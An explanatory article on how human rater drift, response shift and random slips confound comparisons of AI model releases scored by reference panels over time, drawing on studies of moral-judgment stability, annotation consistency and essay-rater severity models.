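# Human rater drift in long-running evaluations of AI values

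## Why a change in panel scores has two possible causes

Human rater drift is a systematic change over time in the score a person or group would give the same material. It can affect essay examiners, clinicians and content moderators, as well as the people AI developers and researchers ask to judge whether a model's answers are honest, harmless or morally acceptable. Developers use such a group, called the reference panel, as the standard for comparing one version of a model, or release, with the next. When two ratings are years apart, the people may have changed as well as the model.

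An invented case shows the difficulty. In 2024 a panel rates the answers of release A for how well they respect users' choices, and the average is 6.8 out of 10. In 2026 a panel rates release B on the same scale, under the same instructions, and the average is 7.4. The developer would like to announce an improvement of 0.6, and there may have been one. But all of the following would have produced the same two averages:

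| Release B compared with release A | 2026 panel compared with 2024 panel | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 better | equally severe | +0.6 |
| no different | 0.6 more lenient | +0.6 |
| 0.3 better | 0.3 more lenient | +0.6 |
| 1.0 better | 0.4 more severe | +0.6 |
| 0.3 worse | 0.9 more lenient | +0.6 |

In the last row the developer announces progress when the model has in fact become worse.

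The problem is easier to see as an equation:

score = quality of the answer − severity of the panel at that time + noise

Quality, which the developer wants to measure, is the score an answer would get on some fixed standard. Severity is how low a rater scores compared with other raters judging the same material, and leniency is its opposite. A whole panel has to be compared with another panel, or with itself at another date. Noise is the random variation in a person's scores when they judge the same material again. Drift is a change in severity from one date to another.

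Subtracting the 2024 score from the 2026 score gives:

0.6 = (quality of B − quality of A) − (severity in 2026 − severity in 2024) + leftover noise

A large panel can make the noise small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and each panel has 400 independent raters, the standard error of each average is 0.1 and that of the difference is about 0.14. A difference of 0.6 is then more than four times what noise alone would typically produce. But this difference depends on two unknowns, the quality of B and the severity of the 2026 panel. If both increased by the same amount, every score would stay the same. Hiring more raters in 2026 or showing them more of B's answers does not help, because the same unknown severity affects every 2026 score. Separating the two unknowns requires material that links the two dates, such as stored answers from release A that the 2026 panel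 also rates.

Statisticians who study the reliability of measurements use nearly the same equation. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each measurement as the sum of a population average, the subject's difference from that average, the rater's bias, and noise. (Severity is their bias with the sign reversed.) They first include an interaction term, because a rater's bias may differ from subject to subject, and then combine it with the noise. That step is risky for ratings of values, because a panel could become more lenient about blunt answers and stricter about flattering ones. Its "severity" would then be an average that depends on which answers it rated.

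Accuracy, as distinct from severity, is how closely a rater's scores match those that experts have set for the same material. Such experts are often available in medicine. For example, *AO Spine-DGOU Osteoporotic Fracture Classification System*, a test of a scheme for classifying spinal fractures, reports agreement with a gold standard separately from agreement among the observers. Experts on whether an answer respects a user's choices are harder to find, and their scores also depend on when they were set. A rater can therefore lose accuracy because the rater's standards changed or because the experts' standards did.

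### What raters of AI values do

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators with two to three years of experience in AI safety evaluation rated answers from three variants of a model, on 30 prompts per model. Each point on the safety scale had a short label, from "completely unsafe" to "completely safe", with "neutral" covering minor safety concerns. The annotators decided for themselves which concerns were minor. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about harm, defined less of its scale. Its raters scored the harm of requests to an AI assistant from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example for 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as the example for 100. They used their own values to place everything in between.

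Some raters choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar different language models' answers are, collected both scores and choices. A choice needs no numerical scale, so a rater who becomes equally more lenient toward both answers will pick the same one as before. The rater's choices can still change if what they care about changes.

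For *CoVal*, an OpenAI data set and the largest recent exercise of this kind, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each prompt. The participants then rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. Hitzig and colleagues observe that people in such settings mostly weigh one value against another, such as caution against helpfulness, and rarely judge only whether an answer is correct. They then scored five models of the GPT-5 family against the resulting criteria. Since the criteria were the same for all five, a change of standard cannot explain the differences in their scores, though a later group of participants might have written other criteria.

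Flagging is a yes-or-no task. For *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), three annotators decided by majority vote whether an AI agent operating a computer had really done something harmful that the user never intended. Before they began, they worked through a set of examples together and cleared up misunderstandings. A session like that brings three people to a common threshold, but another group could hold the same kind of session two years later and settle on a different one.

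Automatic judges, meaning language models that grade other models, now do much of this work and are far cheaper than people, but researchers still check them against human judgments. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used the consensus of two annotators as ground truth for its automatic judge of values. For *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026), three researchers reviewed 648 of the 1,620 value safety scores given by a language model and revised 17 of them. Human labels also determine which of a model's answers count as errors. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), six people labelled 200 items as a "human-reference panel". A language model applied the label "actionable steps" to 73 items, compared with 30 in the panel's reference. The extra labels count as errors only because the panel is the reference, and some would be correct if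 the panel had a broader idea of an actionable step.

Developers also have a principled reason to ask people. No instrument measures respect for a user's choices, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the survey that led to CoVal, argues that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. On that view, the public's judgment is part of what the developer is trying to measure. OpenAI acknowledges that the survey's methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time.

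Careful study design removes some sources of bias, but not rater drift. The two human annotators in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), who judged how far answers flattered the user, did not know which model had written each answer. Hiding the model's name keeps raters from favouring a brand, but a rater whose standard has changed since 2024 will still apply the new standard.

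OpenAI has encountered both causes in its own results. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced a revision of the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and reported encouraging progress on a set of challenging test cases. OpenAI allowed that "policy updates", which change the standard, might account for some of the difference, but believed that most of it came from better alignment of the models themselves. The Model Spec has evolved substantially since its first version in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, but OpenAI could at least compare the written versions. A panel's standard can change without any such record.

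### Three ways a standard can change

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients rate their own health. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "response shift" to an educational study that Howard and colleagues published in 1979. After a programme meant to make them less dogmatic, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, although in interviews they called the programme beneficial. Howard attributed this to a change in their internal standard of dogmatism. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) later distinguished three changes that can produce such a result: recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization.

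Recalibration is a change in where a rater places the points of the scale, while the criteria stay the same. Vanier and colleagues describe a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, with 10 as the worst pain imaginable. Then the patient has renal colic, which is far worse than anything they had imagined, and now rates the same back pain at 3. A panel member could recalibrate in the same way when scoring an AI answer that sets out a user's options fairly but ends with a mild nudge toward one of them. In 2024 the member takes off four points for the nudge. After two years of meeting chatbots that push much harder, the member takes off only two, but still thinks nudging is wrong for the same reason.

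Reprioritization changes how much weight each criterion gets. After a car crash that leaves permanent motor deficits, good relationships may come to matter more to a patient's quality of life than physical functioning. Suppose raters of an AI's answers judge respect for users' choices by two criteria, full information and the absence of lecturing. An answer that earns 5 for information and 9 for not lecturing scores 7.0 with equal weights. If raters come to see lecturing as the more serious fault and give it 70 percent of the weight, the same answer scores 7.8, while an answer that earns 9 for information and 5 for not lecturing falls from 7.0 to 6.2. No single severity figure can describe this change, because the panel has become more lenient toward one answer and more severe toward the other.

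Reconceptualization changes what a criterion means to the person applying it. A patient who has had depression may start to count exhaustion, which they once considered purely physical, as part of mental health. Similarly, a panel in 2024 may take "respecting users' choices" to mean that the model does not refuse or moralize. By 2026 its members may also think a model can disrespect a choice by shaping it, for instance by using what it remembers about a user to make one option feel inevitable. A warm, compliant answer that scored 9 under the older meaning could then score 4, whether the lower score reflects a mistake or an insight.

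The three are not always easy to separate. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies of patients, found that reconceptualization commonly occurred together with reprioritization. The same is probably true of people who rate AI values.

*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives an example very similar to the 6.8 and 7.4. A patient rates his pain at 8 before radiation therapy and at 5 afterwards. His clinician wonders why he still complains after a three-point improvement. Comparing the two scores, the patient decides that the 8 should have been a 6. By his current standard, the improvement is one point.

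Changes like this have distorted measurements of treatment effects. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* (Bulteau, Sauvaget et al., 2019) describes a trial with 155 patients that compared antidepressants with psychotherapy. Recalibration led patients to overstate their symptoms after treatment, compared with their earlier ratings, which hid part of their improvement. The shift was larger in those who had psychotherapy. In another study, of 320 adolescents, recalibration instead made symptoms look milder. A developer therefore cannot assume that panels always become more lenient, or always stricter, and correct their scores by a fixed amount.

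Vanier and colleagues insist that response shift is systematic and distinct from random measurement error. This also applies to panels, so averaging over more people will not remove a shift that the people share. But patients rate themselves and cannot return to last year's pain to rate it again, whereas a developer can keep an answer from release A unchanged and show it to someone again.

### Agreement among raters, and with oneself

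Researchers usually report how far their raters agree, and two statistics do most of the work. Kappa suits categories, such as flagged and not flagged. It corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each flag 10 of 100 answers as violations, and both flag six of the same answers, they agree on those six and on the 86 that neither flagged, or 92 percent of the total. Two people who each flagged 10 answers at random would agree on about 82 percent. Kappa divides the agreement above chance, 0.10, by the most that was possible, 0.18, which gives 0.56. Violations are often rare, so raw agreement can be high even when raters disagree about many of the cases that matter. McHugh's guide to kappa cites a comparison of human and automated inspection of biological samples with 94.2 percent agreement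 and a kappa of 0.555.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. On the widely used scale of Landis and Koch (1977), values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, though McHugh regards anything below 0.60 as inadequate for health research. A version by Fleiss handles three or more raters, and a weighted version counts near misses on a scale as partial agreement. Agreement on judgments about values can fall far below these levels. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), weighted kappa was 0.21 between an automatic judge and people, and 0.10 between the people themselves. Kappa also doesn't distinguish random disagreement from systematic disagreement, as *Inter- and intra-rater reliability of two aquatic safety skill assessment tools* points out, so two careless raters can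 get the same kappa as two careful raters with different thresholds.

The intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences among the things rated. Suppose the variance among the answers is 4, the variance among raters' severities is 1, and the variance of the noise is 1. The absolute agreement form of the ICC counts differences in severity as error and gives 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. The consistency form ignores those differences as long as raters keep the same order and spacing, and gives 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, suggest reading values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and above 0.9 as excellent.

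The ICC depends on the material as well as on the raters. Koo and Li warn that a low value may only mean that the rated items hardly differ. If later releases give uniformly decent answers, so that the variance among answers falls from 4 to 1, the consistency ICC drops from 0.80 to 0.50 even though the raters haven't changed. The ICC can also stay the same when the raters do change. Liljequist and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every rater's bias shifts all the scores but leaves every form of the ICC unchanged.

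Both statistics can describe agreement among different raters (interrater reliability) or one rater's agreement with their own earlier judgments (intrarater reliability). Agreement within the 2024 panel and within the 2026 panel shows interrater reliability in each year. Comparing release A with release B requires something like intrarater reliability over two years, and raters do not always agree with their own earlier judgments. McHugh cites a study of repeated readings of bone density X-rays in which the coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

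For repeated ratings by one person, Koo and Li recommend the absolute agreement form of the ICC, and drift shows why. If a rater scores the same stored answers in 2024 and 2026, without any noise, and gives each exactly 0.6 more the second time, the consistency ICC is a perfect 1.00. With a variance of 4 among the answers, the absolute agreement ICC drops only to 0.96, which is still "excellent" on Koo and Li's scale, even though the shift is as large as the whole difference between 6.8 and 7.4.

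## How often people change their answer to the same moral question

People who answer the same moral question twice within a couple of weeks often give different answers. Developers have to distinguish this noise from drift. If one in seven raters would reverse a verdict from one week to the next, a rater who reverses one between 2024 and 2026 has not necessarily adopted a new standard.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

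Some of the most detailed measurements come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed facts such as the years of life each patient would gain and the number of people who depended on them. The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second through Prolific, an online pool of survey participants. Each person could complete up to ten sessions of 60 pairs over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, three that the researchers expected to be easy and three that they expected to divide people. To keep participants from recognizing a pair and repeating their old answer, the researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of the facts.

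They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's most common answer. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80 percent stable. The other two answers are slips because they differ from the person's usual choice, whether or not that choice was good.

The results cover the people who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 percent on the easy pairs and between 85.8 and 87.9 percent on the divisive ones. Only one pair in the first study really divided people, and stability on it was 89.7 percent. People therefore departed from their usual choice on divisive pairs 10 to 14 percent of the time, although Boerstler and colleagues give a wider range, 10 to 18 percent, in their summary. Individuals varied widely. On the divisive pair in the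 first study, 12 of the 19 participants never changed their answer, while four chose their usual patient only 60 to 70 percent of the time.

Careless clicking explains little of this. In the second study, participants were prompted to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2 percent of cases. They also did not rush. On one divisive pair, people averaged 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the rest. They seem to have wavered because the choice was close.

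A simple decision model shows how somebody with fixed values can waver. Boerstler and colleagues used a standard one, the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person gives each fact a weight:

ln(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = sum over all facts of weight × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose a person's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.4 for each dependant. If patient A would gain 20 more years than patient B and the two are otherwise alike, the weighted difference between them is 2.0, and the person chooses A about 88 percent of the time. With the same weights, if A would gain 10 more years but B has two more dependants, the difference is 1.0 − 0.8, or 0.2, and the person chooses A only 55 percent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and found that people were less stable on pairs where their own weights made the two patients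 nearly equal (a correlation of 0.54 between the size of the difference and stability). They point out that some of these people may have been indifferent, in which case alternating between the patients is not a change of mind.

### When the weights themselves move

The same research group later repeated the experiment with many more people in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They offered five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart, over a little more than eight days. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and participants changed their answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often on pairs where seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

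Keswani and colleagues also tested whether people were changing how they decided. They fitted a separate decision model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then compared two of a person's models, say those from Monday and Friday, on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how often the models' choices agreed beyond chance, much as kappa does. Agreement was lower for sessions further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Steady noise could not have produced this pattern, because someone with fixed weights and a fixed rate of slips would yield two models that disagree about as much after eight days as after two. If disagreement grows with the gap, the weights themselves are probably changing over days, which is reprioritization.

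Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median by how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and by how stable their models were. The 196 people with steadier answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, and gave more weight to the one they already considered most important. Another 153 people, less stable on both measures, kept using many facts and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. The choices alone cannot show whether the first group was getting tired or working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues leave open which of a person's successive preferences an AI should follow.

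However, fitted models make people look less consistent than they are, because 60 answers are not many to fit a model to. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with a simulated participant who always applied the same rules. In their second study, models fitted to that participant's separate sessions agreed on only 88.6 percent of all possible pairs. Models fitted to a real participant's separate sessions agreed on 79.6 percent, so more than half of the apparent disagreement could have come from the fitting. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4 percent, only slightly less than models of the same person. The true gap is probably wider, because the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so had less fitting error.

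People who change their answers are also harder for an AI to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each participant's choices and fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on everybody's choices. One of the small networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unsteady on both measures than for the steadiest group. With GPT-2, which was less accurate for everyone, the gap was 5 points. Random slips would account for much of that difference, because no model can predict them. But when the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its error for the unsteady group also grew with the number of questions since training. This growth was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions and just short of significance for the fourth. An automatic judge trained on a panel's old answers could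 go out of date in the same way.

### Do people change their minds for a reason?

A rater who changes an answer may have thought about the question in the meantime and reached a better one, so not every reversal is noise. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) investigates how often this happens. In the study, 288 people rated the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, an agent can cause one person's death to save five others, and participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it.

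Almost half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. Many changed only in degree, but 14 percent of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. That share ranged from 8 to 20 percent depending on the dilemma. Fifty-four percent of participants reversed themselves on at least one dilemma, so the reversals did not come only from a small group of erratic people.

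A week later, 241 of them rated the dilemmas a third time. A change made for a good reason should generally last, but people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again. About 16 percent of participants told Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong that they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These people accounted for only 19 percent of the reversals between the first two rounds, and some of them had not changed any rating. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking did not reverse themselves more often. These results do not prove that the other reversals were random, because people can respond to reasons they do not remember, but most of the changes within a week look more like wavering than learning.

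In a separate comparison, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements were about as stable as judgments about dilemmas of this kind, which deliberately set one moral concern against another.

### Labelling the same text twice

Raters of AI answers spend much of their time labelling text. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 50 short texts in each of four tasks, then do it again two weeks later. On average, people gave the same label 74.2 percent of the time. Even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5 percent of their labels, so the average wasn't low just because of a few careless people. People were about as consistent in labelling offensive language (74.4 percent) as in the purely linguistic task of deciding whether one sentence follows from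 another (72.6 percent).

These figures are probably lower than a developer would see on ordinary material, because the researchers picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Still, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports almost the same result from an experiment on hate speech. People who labelled the material twice, over a similar interval, repeated 74.5 percent of their labels.

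Developers have no dependable way to identify unstable items in advance, so they can only find out whether raters will repeat a judgment by asking them again. In *Consistency is Key*, two researchers with training in language processing tried to sort the troublesome texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Their agreement was weak (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), and their final categories did not explain which texts people had labelled inconsistently.

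Few researchers measure how often people change their answer to the same question. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a repository of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves, often within a single session. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) say in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks for judging machine-written text contain no such data about their human judges. Automatic judges are also inconsistent. When Haldar and Hockenmaier ran the language model Qwen 3 three times with identical instructions on a test that compares two chatbots, it gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases.

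Abercrombie and colleagues describe two older experiments in which people gave answers less consistent with their earlier ones as the time between repeats grew. One experiment repeated the task after a week, two weeks and a month, and the other after intervals ranging from a few minutes to a few days.

One recent study, *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), used intervals closer to a year, but its only human reader was Shvets herself. She divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "negotiation" or "disruption". She did this three times per myth, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. She placed the segment boundaries in much the same positions each time, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.73, but the labels had a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. Shvets had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the difference.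 In two of the myths, she tended to start the same label one step earlier or later than in another round, a pattern she noticed before she tested for it. A rater of AI answers who behaved like this might stop at the same troubling sentence every year but call it manipulative one year and merely persuasive the next. One person labelling myths is weak evidence for that, and because Shvets did not repeat the task after a few days, she could not tell whether her interpretation had changed over months or she had been unsure each time.

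### Why noise can look like leniency

The studies count inconsistency differently. The kidney studies count how often people depart from their usual answer, whereas the others count how often two answers differ. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip. If a person slips at a rate s, independently each time, this happens with probability 2 × s × (1 − s). A slip rate of 14 percent, for example, makes two answers differ 24 percent of the time. Working backwards from this formula puts all the results on roughly the same footing:

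| Study | Judgment | Reported inconsistency | Approximate slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues | Divisive kidney choices | 10–14% of answers depart from the usual one | 10–14% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Kidney choices, easy to hard | 6–20% of answers depart from the usual one | 6–20% |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Sacrificial dilemmas | 8–20% of ratings cross the midpoint | 4–11% |
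| Abercrombie and colleagues | Offensive language | 26% of labels differ | 15% |

Using a large panel does not make slips of this size harmless. Averaging removes errors that are as likely to go up as down, but errors in yes-or-no judgments don't work that way. A rater who disapproves of an answer can only slip toward approval, and vice versa. When most of the panel disapproves, more raters can therefore slip toward approval than toward disapproval.

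Suppose that 800 of 1,000 raters truly disapprove of an answer, in the sense that disapproval is the verdict they would usually give, and that everyone slips 5 percent of the time. Then 40 of the 800 report approval by mistake and 10 of the other 200 report disapproval, so 770 people, or 77 percent, report disapproval. If everyone slips 15 percent of the time, the two numbers are 120 and 30, and reported disapproval is 71 percent. In general:

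reported share = true share + slip rate × (1 − 2 × true share)

A panel that is more tired in 2026 than in 2024 will therefore look more permissive, although no member's standard has changed. If the developer uses the panel to compare two equally bad releases, the later one will seem six points better. Hiring more raters would not remove this error, just as it would not remove the error caused by a real change in severity.

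The effect reverses when most people approve. If only 20 percent truly disapprove, the two slip rates give 23 and 29 percent, so the tired panel looks stricter. If 50 percent disapprove, the slips cancel out. More noise pulls every result toward an even split, whereas a panel that had become more lenient would report less disapproval of nearly everything. A developer may therefore be able to distinguish noise from leniency by looking at widely condemned and widely accepted answers separately. Numerical scales have a milder version of the problem at their ends, where a rater who usually gives the maximum score of 10 can only slip downward.

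Real slip rates also vary with the question. People slipped only about 1 percent of the time on the easy kidney pairs, so slips hardly change near-unanimous verdicts. When a panel is evenly divided, slips in the two directions cancel out, however common they are. Slips distort the results most when a clear but not overwhelming majority condemns an answer. Tiredness could increase this distortion, but so could a change in the answers themselves. If newer releases misbehave more subtly than older ones, their answers will be harder to judge, and even a fresh and attentive panel will slip more often.

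### From individuals to panels, and from weeks to years

Boerstler and colleagues measured how often individuals changed their answers, but not whether the group's combined judgment was stable. Even if 14 percent of raters reverse their answers, the group's result stays the same when equal numbers switch in each direction.

If 400 people each slip 14 percent of the time, independently of one another, the share who disapprove of a given answer would typically differ by about 2.5 percentage points between two occasions by chance alone. Averaged over 50 answers, the difference would shrink to about a third of a point. A developer could call a change drift only if it were larger than this, so a large panel could detect quite small changes. But this assumes that people slip independently, and a news story that every rater read that morning would move many of them the same way. Even a small movement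 matters on close questions. In one of the divisive kidney pairs, participants chose one patient 52.9 percent of the time across all sessions, and Boerstler and colleagues doubt that anyone could confidently call that patient the group's choice.

The participants in these studies were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and the kidney results include only those who kept coming back. Doctors or patients deciding about kidneys, or trained raters judging AI answers, might change their minds more or less often than these volunteers did.

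The larger gap is the shortage of long-term evidence. Apart from Shvets's rereading of the myths, the new experiments described here lasted about two weeks or less, and a developer cannot use a weak trend over eight days to predict how far a panel will have moved after two years. Some changes would hardly appear in so short a period. Abercrombie and colleagues expect that raters will seldom contradict their own earlier labels while still agreeing with one another, except over longer intervals in which a whole population's values shift, as may have happened after #MeToo and Black Lives Matter.

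## How individual raters become stricter or more lenient

Exam boards employ many of the same people to mark essays for weeks or years, so education researchers can follow individual raters for much longer than the two-week experiments did. Like the developer with two panels, these researchers have to work out whether higher scores come from a more lenient rater or from better essays.

### Estimating one rater's severity

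The standard tool for separating the two is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. It concerns the choice between two adjacent scores, such as 3 and 4:

ln(chance of the higher score / chance of the lower score) = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − threshold

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when the two scores are equally likely and positive when the higher one is more likely. Ability describes the student, difficulty the essay question, and severity the rater. Each step between two scores has its own threshold, because moving from a 3 to a 4 may be much harder than from a 1 to a 2. If the raters were judging AI, the release would replace the student and the prompt would replace the essay question.

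Suppose essays receive 1 to 4 points and the thresholds for the three steps are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. A student with an ability of 1 answers a question with a difficulty of 0, and the rater's severity is also 0. The log-odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1 − 0 − 0 − 1.5, or −0.5, so a 3 is somewhat more likely than a 4. Together, the three steps give a 30 percent chance of a 4 and an average score of 3.09. If the rater's severity rises to 0.5, all three log-odds fall by 0.5. The chance of a 4 drops to 18 percent and the average to 2.80.

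To measure drift, researchers add a term for each rater at each date:

log-odds = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − change in that rater's severity by that date − threshold

Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting Differential Rater Functioning over Time (DRIFT)*, used a Rasch model to find raters who had become stricter or more lenient. Other researchers fit the model separately for each day of marking and compare a rater's severity between days.

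On Monday, two raters, Ana and Ben, mark the same 100 essays pass or fail, and each passes 10 that the other fails. On Friday they both mark another 100 essays. Ben passes 16 that Ana fails, and Ana passes 8 that Ben fails. In the Rasch model, the estimated difference between their severities is the logarithm of the ratio of essays only Ben passed to essays only Ana passed. It was ln(10/10), or 0, on Monday and ln(16/8), or 0.69, on Friday, so Ana has become stricter relative to Ben.

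Both raters saw the same essays, so comparing their verdicts cancels out even a large difference in quality between Monday's essays and Friday's.

However, the counts would look the same if Ana had not changed and Ben had become more lenient. If both had become stricter by the same amount, the disagreements would have stayed evenly split and the estimated difference would still be 0. Researchers therefore need a fixed reference. They can assume that the group's average severity stays constant, or include essays that experts have already scored.

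### What raters have to share

Ideally, every rater would score every essay, but few exam boards can afford that. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reports that large tests such as TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, assign two raters to each essay and call in a third if their scores differ by two points or more. If ten raters split 1,080 essays evenly, with two raters per essay, each rater scores 216 essays and each of the 45 possible pairs has 24 in common.

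Not every pair of raters needs to score the same essays. If Ana shares essays with Ben, and Ben shares others with Carla, Ana and Carla can be compared through Ben. But if the raters form two groups with no essays in common, a group with low scores could be strict or could have had weaker essays. The exam board can then only assign essays at random and assume that both groups got equally good ones. It is also hard to estimate how strict raters are if they score few essays. When Park simulated a design with uneven workloads, the estimates for two raters who had scored only 50 and 60 essays were off by more than 6 and 10 percent. When all raters scored the same number of essays, most of the errors for those two were below 2.5 percent.

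Comparing dates also requires overlap between them, as another of Park's simulations shows. Ten simulated raters scored two batches of essays on a four-point scale. Their standards did not change, but the share of essays that belonged in the top two categories rose from 43 percent in the first batch to 57 percent in the second. Park analysed each batch separately with the graded response model, a relative of the Rasch model. The raters' estimated thresholds were about 0.9 lower for the second batch, as if all ten had become more lenient. Separate analyses assume that the average essay is equally good in each batch, so the improvement in the essays lowered the raters' estimated thresholds instead.

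A developer who analysed the 2024 and 2026 panels separately could make the same mistake. They would attribute a real improvement in the releases to lenient raters, and correcting for leniency would then remove that improvement from the scores.

### Drift from day to day

The same performance can get a different score depending on when an examiner sees it. In a clinical skills exam described in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, examiners scored the same filmed performances 1.3 points (6.2 percent) lower when they came late in the sequence than when they came early. The effect is small, and in other exams of this type scores have risen as the exam went on, so examiners do not always get stricter.

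Congdon and McQueen (2000), whose study Park reviews, followed 16 raters over seven days as they marked essays by 8,285 elementary school students. They found that severity differed significantly between raters, and also from day to day for the same rater. They concluded that severity should be estimated separately for each occasion.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tried to reduce drift while marking was still under way. They estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods of scoring an essay for California's Golden State Examination. They gave the results to the "table leaders", who interpreted them and passed them on to the raters. Strict and lenient raters moved closer to the group's average severity.

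It is unclear whether the feedback caused the convergence, because the planned comparison with a control condition failed. Hoskens and Wilson believed that the table leaders had contaminated the comparison, presumably because what the leaders learned in one condition affected how they led the other. The raters might have converged without feedback, just by working together. Part of the convergence could also be a statistical effect. A rater who looks unusually strict in the first period often does so partly because of estimation error, and will look more typical in the second period without having changed. Convergence also shows only that the raters became more alike, and the average they moved toward could itself have been shifting.

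A year earlier, Wilson and Case had given raters similar feedback every half day and still found significant drift between periods. Park reports that the effect of such feedback differed from rater to rater.

Experience does not seem to protect raters from drift. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that novices, experienced raters and team leaders were about equally accurate when scoring an English essay, and that the three groups' accuracy changed over time in similar ways. Individuals in every group varied significantly from one time to another. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, found similar results among 1,329 raters of a school test taken in 11 US states and territories. Neither experience nor education predicted how closely raters' scores matched those of experts, although performance on the qualifying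 test did. Individual accuracy varied from day to day, but the raters as a group did not become more or less accurate.

This last result is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Palermo measured accuracy as the size of the gap between the rater's score and the expert's, ignoring whether the rater scored higher or lower. If raters were slightly too strict in the first week and too lenient by the same amount in the third, their average accuracy would be the same in both weeks, even though their standard had changed.

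Park reports that McKinley and Boulet (2004) followed raters of a clinical skills test for three months and found that some who had been stable over days or weeks drifted significantly. This limits how long an exam board can rely on an estimate of a rater's severity. Harik and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, studied the clinical skills exam for US medical licences. According to Park, correcting scores with earlier severity estimates worked for one or two months, but after five or six months it no longer helped and could make the scores worse.

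*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou, 2020) covers 13 years of marking, from 2002 to 2014, in a national exam of English as a foreign language. Individual raters' severity was unstable and difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one year to the next. A developer who carefully measured each panel member's severity in 2024 therefore could not rely on those figures to correct the same people's scores in 2026.

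### Drift toward the middle of the scale

A rater can change without becoming stricter or more lenient overall. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high school students take for college credit. As scoring progressed, some raters became significantly more or less accurate, and others began to use the scale's categories differently.

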